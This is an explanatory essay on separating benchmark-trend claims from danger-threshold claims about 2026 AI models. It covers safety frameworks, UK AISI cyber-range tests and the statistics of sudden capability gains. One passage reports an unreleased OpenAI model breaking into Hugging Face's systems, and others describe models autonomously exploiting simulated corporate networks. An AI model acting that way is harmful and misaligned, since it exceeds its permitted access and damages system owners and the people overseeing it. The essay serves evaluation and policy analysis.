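# Separating steady progress from crossed danger thresholds in public claims about AI models

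## The two claims and the terms they use

A trend claim compares an AI model with the line drawn through earlier models' scores. A threshold claim is that a model can, or cannot, do a specified dangerous thing at a specified level, such as breaking into well-protected computer systems without a person guiding it. Companies usually make both claims when they launch a new model, sometimes in the same sentence. The two need different evidence, and either can be true when the other is false.

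On April 7, 2026, the company Anthropic announced a language model called Claude Mythos Preview. It also published a system card, the report of test results that a company releases alongside a model. The abstract of the *System Card* (2026) describes "a striking leap" in test scores over Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Two paragraphs later, the *System Card* says that the new model's "large increase in capabilities" led Anthropic not to release it to the general public.

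In the body of the card, Anthropic gave hacking as the main reason for not releasing the model generally, though someone who read only the abstract would probably conclude that the jump in scores had made it too dangerous to release. The model could, on its own, find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a program's makers do not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers, so Anthropic offered it only to partners that maintain important software, for defensive work. Anthropic judged the risk of catastrophe from chemical and biological weapons to be low. It also judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research, even though the model's gains were above the earlier trend. Nobody could have predicted these different conclusions from the rise in scores alone.

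### Scores, indices and the trend

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. For example, OSWorld 2.0 tests how well a model operates a computer. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported in its launch post that the model scored 72.6% on this benchmark, compared with 65.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

A capability index combines many benchmark scores into one number, which makes it possible to compare models released years apart. The research group Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its points mean little by themselves, but for comparison, GPT-4 scored about 126 in March 2023 and GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025. To find the trend, Epoch fitted a straight line to the scores of the thirteen "reasoning" models (models that work through a problem at length before answering) that each set a new record on release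 between September 2024 and June 2026. The line rises by 14 points a year. Epoch also drew a band around the line that should contain the next record-setting model nine times out of ten. A model inside the band is on trend, or trend-continuous, and a model above the band is above trend.

"Better than any earlier model" is therefore not a trend claim. If the trend line rises by 14 points a year, a leading company that releases a model six months after its last one needs a gain of about seven points just to keep pace with the trend. A "leap" is normally a comparison with one predecessor, which may have been weak for its date.

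### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example through hacking or biological weapons. Some of these evaluations are ordinary benchmarks on dangerous subjects, while others produce no results that can be plotted on a trend line. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had experts probe the model's knowledge of biological weapons and ran an uplift trial on virology protocols. Uplift is how much better people perform a task with the model than with the other tools available to them.

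The consequences of such results depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability, defined in a company's or regulator's framework, that trigger safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reviews the frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. Anthropic calls its framework a "responsible scaling policy", and OpenAI calls its own a "preparedness framework". In the paper's model, a good framework is a set of if-then rules. If a measure of risk reaches a given level, safeguards of a given strength must be in place, and a company that cannot provide them should pause.

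In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, OpenAI tracks three fields in which it thinks AI could cause severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It defines two thresholds in each field, High and Critical.

| Field | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools of 2021 | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole making of a biological threat through connected equipment, with no human involved |
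| Cybersecurity | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of practically important flaws | Finds zero-day flaws of all severities in many well-protected critical systems and builds working attacks from them, with no human involved, or devises and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal alone |
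| AI self-improvement | Has the effect of giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Fully automates AI research, for example by producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time that it took in 2024, for several months running |

A model that crosses the High threshold needs security controls during development and, in the two weapons-related fields, safeguards against misuse before release. The requirements for the Critical threshold are stricter, and OpenAI commits to safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, and to halting further development until it has specified which safeguards would be adequate.

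Most of these definitions measure a model against a fixed reference point, such as the tools of 2021 or a well-protected target, rather than against the previous model. Being above or below the trend therefore does not determine whether a model meets them. Automated AI research is the exception because its threshold is partly a speed. Anthropic's version is whether AI compresses two years of progress into one, so a measured change in the trend is directly relevant to it.

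The definitions also leave much to judgement, such as what counts as "meaningful" help or a "reasonably hardened" target. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The best framework got 34% and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and the reviewers found that thresholds often rested on subjective words with no measurable condition. Two careful people can read the same test results and disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is a real weakness in threshold claims but does not turn them into trend claims.

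Companies revise their policies, so a threshold claim needs to be read against the version in force when the company made it. Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview under the third version of its policy, which Anthropic (2026) introduced in February and described as a "voluntary framework". The latest version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is 3.4, in effect since July 8. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, dated April 15, 2025, still appears to be in force in December 2026, but the company is replacing it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the rewrite on August 18. In late September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices".

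Calling these frameworks "voluntary" is also less accurate than it was. California now requires large developers to publish one, and Stelling and colleagues note that the law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. The European Union's code of practice for AI also asks signatories to supply one. OpenAI keeps a second document for legal compliance, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which warns that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

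### Findings and decisions

A threshold claim is a finding about a model. The company then decides whether to restrict the model, add safeguards or release it. It can have at least three grounds for that decision, so people can't reliably infer the finding from it. They often try to, taking a restricted release as proof of danger or a general release as proof of safety.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that GPT-6 Astra met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity, the first model the company had placed at that level. Under OpenAI's framework, the finding required stronger safeguards but did not require the company to withhold the model. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of "the most capable model we have ever broadly deployed". OpenAI had decided that its safeguards reduced the risk far enough, and it initially reserved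 the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the company's admission that the limits would also block some legitimate defensive work.

The action may instead be precautionary. A precautionary designation treats a model as if it had crossed a threshold because the evidence cannot exclude it. A statement that OpenAI treats a model as High therefore does not mean that OpenAI found it to be High. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company determined on August 7 that Astra *may* have reached Critical and extended its monitoring from that date, more than three weeks before it reported that the model had reached Critical. A company can also take the precaution before a model exists. In December 2025, a short Bloomberg item titled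 *OpenAI* (Coulton, 2025) reported that the company was planning as though its new models could pose a High risk.

A company may also choose to act when its policy does not require it to. In a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card, Anthropic stated that its Responsible Scaling Policy requirements were not the reason it withheld the model. OpenAI broadly released a model that had crossed its highest cybersecurity threshold, while Anthropic withheld one that its policy would have let it release. Inferring each company's findings from its release decision would therefore have given the wrong answer in both cases.

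A decision about a model can also have causes outside that model. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, after a different, unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A headline about the pause would have been poor evidence about what Astra could do.

What a model can do also differs from what an ordinary customer can get it to do. Companies try to measure the full ability first and then add protections. The hacking results that OpenAI published for Astra came from a version with special access for security work. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that try to trick the model into giving forbidden hacking help. Those refusals matter a great deal to the decision to release the model, but they do not change the finding that it has the underlying ability.

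### Four combinations

A trend claim and a threshold claim can each be true or false, which gives four combinations, and models from 2026 can serve as examples of all four. The table uses the trend in general ability.

| | Threshold not crossed | Threshold crossed |
|---|---|---|
| **On trend** | GPT-5.6 Sol, cybersecurity at OpenAI's Critical level: close to the ECI line, and assessed as High only | GPT-6 Astra, cybersecurity at OpenAI's Critical level: inside the ECI band, but able to build working attacks on well-protected systems |
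| **Above trend** | Claude Mythos Preview, automated AI research: gains above the earlier trend, which Anthropic attributes to causes other than AI speeding up research | Claude Mythos Preview, cybersecurity by the wording of OpenAI's High level: finds and exploits unknown flaws in major systems on its own |

Astra's general ability was in line with the trend. OpenAI's announcement could easily be read as a claim that Astra broke it, because OpenAI called the model "a significant step up in cyber capabilities" in the same sentence in which it announced the Critical finding. For September 3, the day of the release, Epoch AI had projected a score of 165.3, with a band from 162.0 to 170.8. *The Epoch Brief* of November 11, 2026 gives Astra 169, in the upper half of that band. The comparison is slightly rough because the score comes from a later edition of the index than the projection. Astra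 improved on Sol by about eight points in eight weeks, while the trend line rose by only two, but Sol, at 161.1, had started two points below the line.

Another index also shows no break. The model-testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) put Astra six points above Sol on its own general index, level with a rival, Claude Fable 5.1. OODA Loop's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* relayed an early reading in which Astra performed about as well as Sol. These results don't settle where Astra would fall on a line drawn through hacking tests alone.

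No company made the designation in the bottom-right cell. Anthropic does not use OpenAI's scale, so the placement comes from comparing Anthropic's description of Mythos Preview with OpenAI's definition of High, which a model can meet by automating the discovery and exploitation of practically important flaws. GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026, would be a weaker entry for the top-right cell because it scored 156.2 when the line stood at 157.1, and OpenAI treated it as High in cybersecurity as a precaution.

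A model can be in different cells for different domains. Mythos Preview, for example, has one score on general ability but opposite answers on hacking and automated research. A model's cell also depends on the threshold level. Sol is in the left-hand column only because the table uses the Critical threshold. OpenAI had assessed it as High in cybersecurity, so a table using that lower threshold would put it in the right-hand column, even though the model and its score would be the same.

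## How steady progress can produce a new danger

A model can go from almost never succeeding at a particular task to almost always succeeding while its general ability rises steadily. Part of the explanation is arithmetic, and part is what an attack costs and who can carry it out.

### One hard task

The arithmetic is already built into capability indices. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* gives the formula that links a model's capability to its score on a benchmark:

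predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, a, reflects how widely the questions vary in difficulty. Epoch estimates all three from benchmark results. When C equals D, the predicted score is 50%. The graph of predicted score against C is an S-shaped (logistic) curve, nearly flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

The same formula can describe a single task that a model attempts many times, with the score as its success rate. Suppose the task has a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.25 (both invented for this example), and the best model's capability rises by seven points every six months, the pace of the ECI trend.

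| Months elapsed | Capability (C) | Success rate on the task |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141 | 1% |
| 6 | 148 | 5% |
| 12 | 155 | 22% |
| 18 | 162 | 62% |
| 24 | 169 | 90% |
| 30 | 176 | 98% |

Capability rises by the same amount in every row. The first seven-point gain in capability raises the success rate by about four percentage points, but the seven-point gain in the six months after month 12 raises it by forty. Over those six months, a tool that failed almost four times in five starts to work more than half the time.

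The slope determines how fast the success rate changes. With a slope of 0.25, the rate takes about 15 months to climb from 10% to 90%, and with a slope of 0.5 it takes about 7.5 months. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard questions should have a shallow slope, because models learn to answer the easy ones long before the hard ones. The slope for a single task can be much steeper. A benchmark's average score may therefore rise slowly while individual tasks go quickly from failure to success, one after another.

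The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests AI models with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, no model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded at them 73% of the time.

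"Steady" here means steady on the index. In the formula, each extra point of capability multiplies the odds of success by the same factor, so the same data can show a straight line on the index and a sudden climb on one task.

### Tasks made of many steps

A break-in to a company's network usually takes dozens of steps, and the attacker needs all of them to work. Suppose that every step has the same chance of success, p, that the steps are independent of each other, and that the attempt ends at the first failure. The chance of completing all n steps is then p^n, and the average number of steps completed is p(1 − p^n)/(1 − p). For an attack with 32 steps, this gives:

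| Success rate per step | Average steps completed | Chance of completing all 32 |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 5.6 | 0.6% |
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% |
| 95.3% | 16 | 21% |
| 97.6% | 22 | 46% |
| 99% | 27 | 72% |

When the success rate per step rises from 95.3% to 97.6%, average progress rises by six steps and the chance of completing the attack more than doubles. A test of single steps would hardly show the difference. At the slope of 0.25 used earlier, this increase would take a gain of less than three index points, or about ten weeks of progress at the trend rate.

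In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculated how long a task a model can complete at a given success rate, s. Under the same assumptions, the answer is ln(s)/ln(p) steps, where p is the chance of getting each step right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps, and one at 99.5% has an even chance of completing 138. Halving the failure rate per step roughly doubles the length of the task the model can complete. Progress that seems to be slowing on short tests can therefore still produce large gains on long ones.

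### The 32-step attack

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated attack on a company network that runs from first reconnaissance to full takeover in 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Claude Opus 4.6, the best earlier model, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Mythos Preview completed 22 on average and was the first model to finish, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts.

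These are the averages in the table for 95.3% and 97.6%, where the simple calculation gives completion rates of 21% and 46%. Both models finished less often, although ten attempts are too few to prove much. A model with a true completion rate of 21% would fail all ten attempts about 9% of the time, so the gap between 0 and 3 completions is partly luck. A model with a true rate of 46% would finish three or fewer attempts about a quarter of the time. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released soon afterwards, also averaged about 22 steps, and The Decoder reported that it finished 2 of 10 attempts.

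All three results fall on the low side, probably because the steps are not equally hard. At the opposite extreme, every step is certain to succeed except the seventeenth. A model that never passes that step completes 16 steps and no attacks, while one that passes it 37.5% of the time completes 22 steps on average and finishes 37.5% of its attempts. This one-barrier version is obviously too simple, but it fits the figures for both Claude models better than p^n does. Runs do stall at particular steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that, in a later test, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether such stalls come from a lack of hacking skill or from difficulty in keeping a long plan going.

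If there are barriers, a model's average progress can stay flat until it acquires the one missing skill, so the change is more abrupt than p^n implies and harder to predict.

The assumption that an attempt ends at the first failure is also wrong, because AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which left plenty of room to try again. If a model gets a step right half the time and can try it four times, it passes the step 94% of the time and would complete all 32 steps in 13% of runs. With five tries per step, it would complete them in 36% of runs. The "success rate per step" therefore depends partly on the budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) found that larger budgets kept improving the results of all ten models studied on capture-the-flag exercises, and of three of the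 five on The Last Ones. Newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks and solving them more reliably.

The chance of success at each step can also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge. Qwen3-32B, the best of the models that answered without reasoning first, was almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns its chance of having made no mistakes fell below 50%. Models became more likely to err when they could see their own earlier mistakes. Reasoning models did not show this effect, and GPT-5 managed more than 2,100 steps. So p^n overestimates the chance of success for some models and underestimates it for models that notice and repair their mistakes.

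Steady progress does not fully explain what happened in April. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, tracked the length of hacking tasks that the best models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long the tasks take experts. In February, AISI had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded that trend, and AISI could not yet tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a faster trend. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a version saved at a different point in training) completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated network, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10. The earlier checkpoint had never completed Cooling Tower.

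The danger AISI found in April was limited. The Last Ones had no active defenders and little defensive software, and a model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI had already given the model access to the network. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company systems once inside, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

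### From no successes to all of them

In December, AISI published a more extreme result from a harder test, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

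Sol and GPT-6 Astra are about eight points apart on the ECI. At a slope of 0.25, eight points can raise a success rate from 27% to 73% at most. Going from no successes to success every time requires a task whose success rate rises much more steeply with ECI score, a bigger gain in hacking than in general ability, or possibly both. AISI reported that the Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which it had not seen in its earlier simulated networks, so a barrier of the kind described above is a plausible explanation. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) relays two of AISI's cautions about the size of the jump: Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting, and AISI cannot quantify how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

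In *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, Zorz (2026) lists further limits. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system was responding to the intrusion. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services from the start.

### Cheaper attempts

A model can become more dangerous without succeeding at a task more often. Both Astra models solved Zero Energy every time, but Zorz reports that the median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

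A low success rate matters less as attempts get cheaper. If an attack works once in 20 attempts, each success costs an average of $1,700 at $85 an attempt, but only $100 at $5 an attempt. A criminal who expects to make $300 from a successful attack on a small company would lose money at the higher price and make money at the lower one. If many possible victims are worth roughly that much, a steady fall in cost makes a large number of them profitable to attack at about the same time.

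AISI's July study of open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) shows how widely prices vary. A run of 100 million tokens on one of its simulated networks cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The cheapest model was also the weakest of the three, so these are not prices for equally capable attempts. In a separate AISI project on a real computing system, one model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150 in tokens. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

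### Fewer false alarms

When a model searches software for flaws, someone has to check its reports, and too many false alarms can make the search not worth running. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions, one of which has a serious flaw. A model spots the flaw 80% of the time and wrongly flags 2% of the sound functions. Each search raises about 20 false alarms, so an expert has to check an average of about 26 reports for each real flaw found. If the false-alarm rate falls to 0.1%, the expert has to check an average of between two and three.

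On a benchmark where half the functions are flawed, this improvement would raise the model's accuracy only from 89% to 90%, but it would let the same expert confirm more than ten times as many flaws.

Checking may become unnecessary if the model can prove that a flaw is real by exploiting it. The security-testing firm Irregular found an example in its work for OpenAI. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes how the model found a way for a phone app to alter text messages without permission, tried the attack on databases of its own, and only then used it on the target message. This single case doesn't establish how often the model raises false alarms. Where models can do this routinely, computing power rather than expert time limits the search, and an attacker can buy more computing power far more easily than hire more experts.

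### Less skilled users

The number of people able to carry out an attack also grows unevenly as the required skill falls. If skill follows a bell curve, about 1 person in 740 is at least three standard deviations above average, 1 in 44 is at least two, and 1 in 6 is at least one. Lowering the requirement from three standard deviations to two therefore multiplies the number of capable people by 17, and lowering it from two to one multiplies that number by 7. Few of these people would want to attack anyone, but the number who do probably grows with the total.

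In the Zero Energy test, the models received an objective but no instructions on how to reach it, so whoever gave the order would not have needed to know how to break into a network. However, AISI's specialists had set up the attacking computer and connected it to the target. According to Zorz, AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. The evidence that models can work alone is therefore much stronger than the evidence about what a novice could do with one.

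### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether abilities really appear suddenly as models grow. That year, Jason Wei and colleagues published *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. According to *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), they plotted accuracy against model scale and found that on many tasks accuracy rose sharply at a certain scale, which earlier scaling formulas had not predicted. They called such abilities emergent.

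In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the jumps might be a "mirage" created by the choice of metric. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their case: scores on all-or-nothing measures, such as exact match, jump while the probabilities of the right tokens improve smoothly and predictably. The same p^n formula applies here. If all ten tokens in an answer must be correct, a rise from 80% to 95% accuracy per token raises the share of correct answers from 11% to 60%.

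The reply is a good argument against inferring a break in the trend from a jump in one score. It is much weaker against a threshold claim, because the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters there. If an attacker takes over a company's network, the damage is the same even if the attacker's success rate per step had been rising smoothly for years.

Later work has found that some jumps remain when the metric is smooth. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models differing only in their random starting conditions clustered into a high-scoring group and a low-scoring group on an addition task, with few in between. Performance on the task seemed to improve gradually or suddenly depending on which runs the researchers plotted.

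Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the cause inside Pythia, a family of small research models, using five sizes with ten random starts each. On a simple repetition task, the probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training, then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints. Because that probability is continuous, all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain the jump. The jump came at different times in different runs, and earlier on average in larger models. It coincided with the model learning which earlier words to draw on. Copying that pattern into the previous checkpoint recovered most of the ability, so learning the pattern had been the bottleneck.

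A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), similarly concludes that some jumps disappear under continuous metrics but others remain. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on particular tasks is still difficult to predict, even with carefully built metrics.

Both sides were therefore partly right. The newer experiments suggest how a smooth index and sudden abilities can coexist. An average over hundreds of abilities that appear at scattered times will look smooth, and it is little help in predicting which ability will appear next. But the experiments used small models and simple tasks, and nobody has shown that hacking skill appears in the largest models in the same way.

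### Is the threshold arbitrary?

If ability rises smoothly, any danger threshold can look arbitrary. A model that completes an attack 46% of the time is more dangerous than one that completes it 21% of the time, but no percentage in between marks the point at which a model "can" do it. Moving the threshold slightly would change how some models are classified, even though the models would be the same.

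This criticism is fair when a threshold is defined only by a test score. Such a threshold is a convention, though companies need conventions to decide when safeguards apply. The criticism is weaker when something outside the model sets the threshold, such as the criminal's break-even price or the capacity of defenders. A software company that can repair 100 flaws a month has no backlog if it receives 90 reports a month. If reports rise to 110, an increase of less than a quarter, its backlog grows by ten every month for as long as they keep coming at that rate.

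In *5 Takes on Mythos*, the blogger foxphilip calls the way steady progress can produce a new danger a "dangerous threshold effect". Risk from AI hacking had been building for several years, and people could reasonably answer that there was no evidence of real-world impact, until suddenly that answer was no longer defensible. foxphilip adds that even if Mythos Preview was "on trend", this only shows how steep the trend is.

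British officials make a similar argument about defenders. In *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) reported a warning from Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that attackers can now find and exploit long-tolerated flaws on a far larger scale. Horne did not attribute the danger to new methods of attack. Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, argued that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). After the Zero Energy results, the NCSC told all organisations that the "risk calculus" had changed (*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, 2026).

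But the sharp rise in harm is still a forecast. By November, software makers were fixing flaws at record rates, including more than a thousand in a single month in the Linux operating system, but experts had not seen a matching rise in attacks. Defenders may have more spare capacity than the argument assumes, or attackers may be slow to adopt the new tools.

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity is based on this kind of change, since a model meets it by removing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking. This makes the threshold better founded than a test-score cut-off but harder to apply, because whether a bottleneck is gone depends on prices, attackers and repair teams as well as the model.

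## How far one domain can run ahead of general ability

A model can be unremarkable on general benchmarks and still be newly dangerous in one domain. This rarely happens with a leading company's best general-purpose model, whose strongest field is usually only a few months of progress ahead of its others. It happens more often with cheaper models, which can reach a fixed danger threshold some months after the leading models did, and it can happen with models trained further in one field. Narrow scientific tools are the extreme case, since general benchmarks cannot test most of them.

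"Unremarkable" here means behind the best models of the day. For the reasons already given, a leading model that is on trend can also be newly dangerous without being unusually strong in any one field.

### Evidence that abilities rise together

Benchmark scores give a good deal of support to the view that general ability largely determines a model's skill at hacking or biology. If it does, a model with a middling general score could hardly excel at either. In *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, Epoch AI analysed the scores behind the ECI using principal component analysis, a standard way to estimate how many separate abilities a set of tests measures.

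The method starts with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. The first component is the weighted sum of the columns that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The second is the weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first component would capture nearly all of the variation if the benchmarks all measured one ability, but no component would capture much if they measured unrelated abilities.

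Epoch AI found that the first component captured about half the variance (a measure of how much the models differ). The weights were all positive and fairly even, so a model that did well on science questions also tended to do well on programming and mathematics. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) gives 40–60% as the usual share for tests of human mental ability. Its own figure for AI models was 90%, but this came from only five benchmarks and 19 models.

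Rank correlations lead to a similar conclusion. A rank correlation is 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median of 0.73. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.73 means that two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order slightly more than 75% of the time. The rate is about 80% within a category and 75% across categories, so the subject of a test makes surprisingly little difference.

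### Why these figures overstate the case

Epoch AI warns that the correlations depend heavily on which models the sample contains. One of its benchmarks has scores for models from GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, to Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Almost any test would rank Claude Opus 4.5 higher, whatever skill it measured. A benchmark that covers only models released within a year or so could much more easily rank them differently from other tests.

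A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model's level in each field equals its general ability plus a quirk specific to that field, and these quirks have a standard deviation of three index points. If general ability also has a standard deviation of three points among models released in the same month, the correlation between any two fields is 0.5. If the models are instead released over three years, and general ability rises by 14 points a year, the correlation is about 0.95, even though the quirks are no smaller.

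A model's best and worst fields can therefore differ by several points even when the correlation is high. On a task where success rises steeply with ability, a gap that size can greatly change the success rate.

Differences in model size inflate the correlations in the same way. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) analysed results from a public leaderboard and concluded that the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size. Larger models do better on nearly everything, so a sample that mixes small and large models will show a strong general factor even if models of equal size have quite different strengths.

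The general factor looked less stable when Krakauer divided the models by release date. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but 64% among those released from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. The later group contained only four models, so the drop is weak evidence at most that models have become more specialised.

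Variation outside the first component is not necessarily specialisation. When Epoch AI compared its components with those from random data of the same shape, the second was of borderline statistical significance and the later ones were small enough to be noise.

### Evidence that one field can pull ahead

The second component gives positive weight to agentic tests, in which a model completes a long task by operating software, and negative weight to tests of vision and the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI, so Epoch AI named the component "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and its models were better at agentic work, and worse at advanced mathematics, than expected from their general ability.

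Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why a single component explains so much. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it makes a model better at everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each takes separate work, but companies pay to improve them all because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds.

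The difference matters for threshold claims. In a deep world, a general score would be good evidence of a model's ability in hacking or biology. In a contingent world, a company could spend heavily on one field and produce a model that was exceptional there and ordinary elsewhere. DeepMind's AlphaGo was an example in the 2010s, since it could beat any human at the board game Go but do nothing else. The best example of a deep world is early language models, which overtook specialised systems on many language tasks just by learning to predict text.

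Epoch AI counts Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent view. It thinks companies' heavy spending on training data for particular industries may be stronger evidence, though that training could also improve performance in other fields. The most likely answer is a mixture: skills carry over between related fields, but a company still has to pay for the final improvements in each one.

Hardly any of the evidence for a general factor also concerns hacking. According to Epoch AI, its general index (ECI) contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, and the group had to add 34 to build its Cyber-ECI. Its study of correlations sorted benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", with no separate category for cybersecurity. If a company improved a model's hacking and nothing else, the model's ECI score would barely move. That score is therefore only indirect evidence about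 hacking, and its value depends on how closely hacking ability follows skills such as programming.

### Reading a domain index

A domain index is the same kind of number as the ECI but computed only from benchmarks in one field. To calculate one, Epoch AI keeps the difficulty and slope of each benchmark from the general index and estimates the model's capability again from its scores in that field alone. (For the Cyber-ECI, it first refits the general index with the hacking benchmarks included.)

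Suppose a model scores 160 on the mathematics index and 155 on the general one. It does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general score of 160, but less well on other benchmarks. At 14 points a year, the five-point gap equals about four months of progress by the leading models.

The general index includes the mathematics benchmarks, so the gap understates the difference between mathematics and other fields. If mathematics made up a third of the general score, the model's level in other fields would be roughly 152.5, and the real difference would be 7.5 points. The Cyber-ECI is largely unaffected by this problem because the general index includes so little hacking.

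Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) explains that the index reflects how hard tasks are for AI models on average, so its scores compare a model with other AI models, not with people. A model that scores higher in mathematics than in programming is not necessarily closer to a human expert in mathematics, and a high Cyber-ECI does not by itself mean that a model has crossed a threshold defined by what it can attack.

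Small gaps may also be noise. Epoch AI publishes domain scores based on as few as two benchmarks, provided the model scores between 5% and 95% on each. Even the general scores of well-tested models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, have 90% uncertainty intervals about three points wide.

Epoch AI's domain indices cannot show whether models across the industry are improving faster in one field than in others over the long run, because Epoch scales all the indices to rise at the same overall pace as the general index. If every company's models began to improve at mathematics twice as fast as at anything else, the typical mathematics score would still rise in step with the general one. A domain index can show a sudden jump by one model, or one company's models moving from below average to above average in a field. For hacking, however, faster improvement across the industry may be the more worrying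 possibility.

### Gaps in leading models

The best models of late 2026 have only modest gaps between their general and domain scores. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a general score of 166, a record 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering. Its mathematics score was four points above its general score, equivalent to between three and four months of progress. Its two domain scores were six points apart, or about five months. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 overall and 167 in software engineering, so it was behind Astra overall but ahead in that field.

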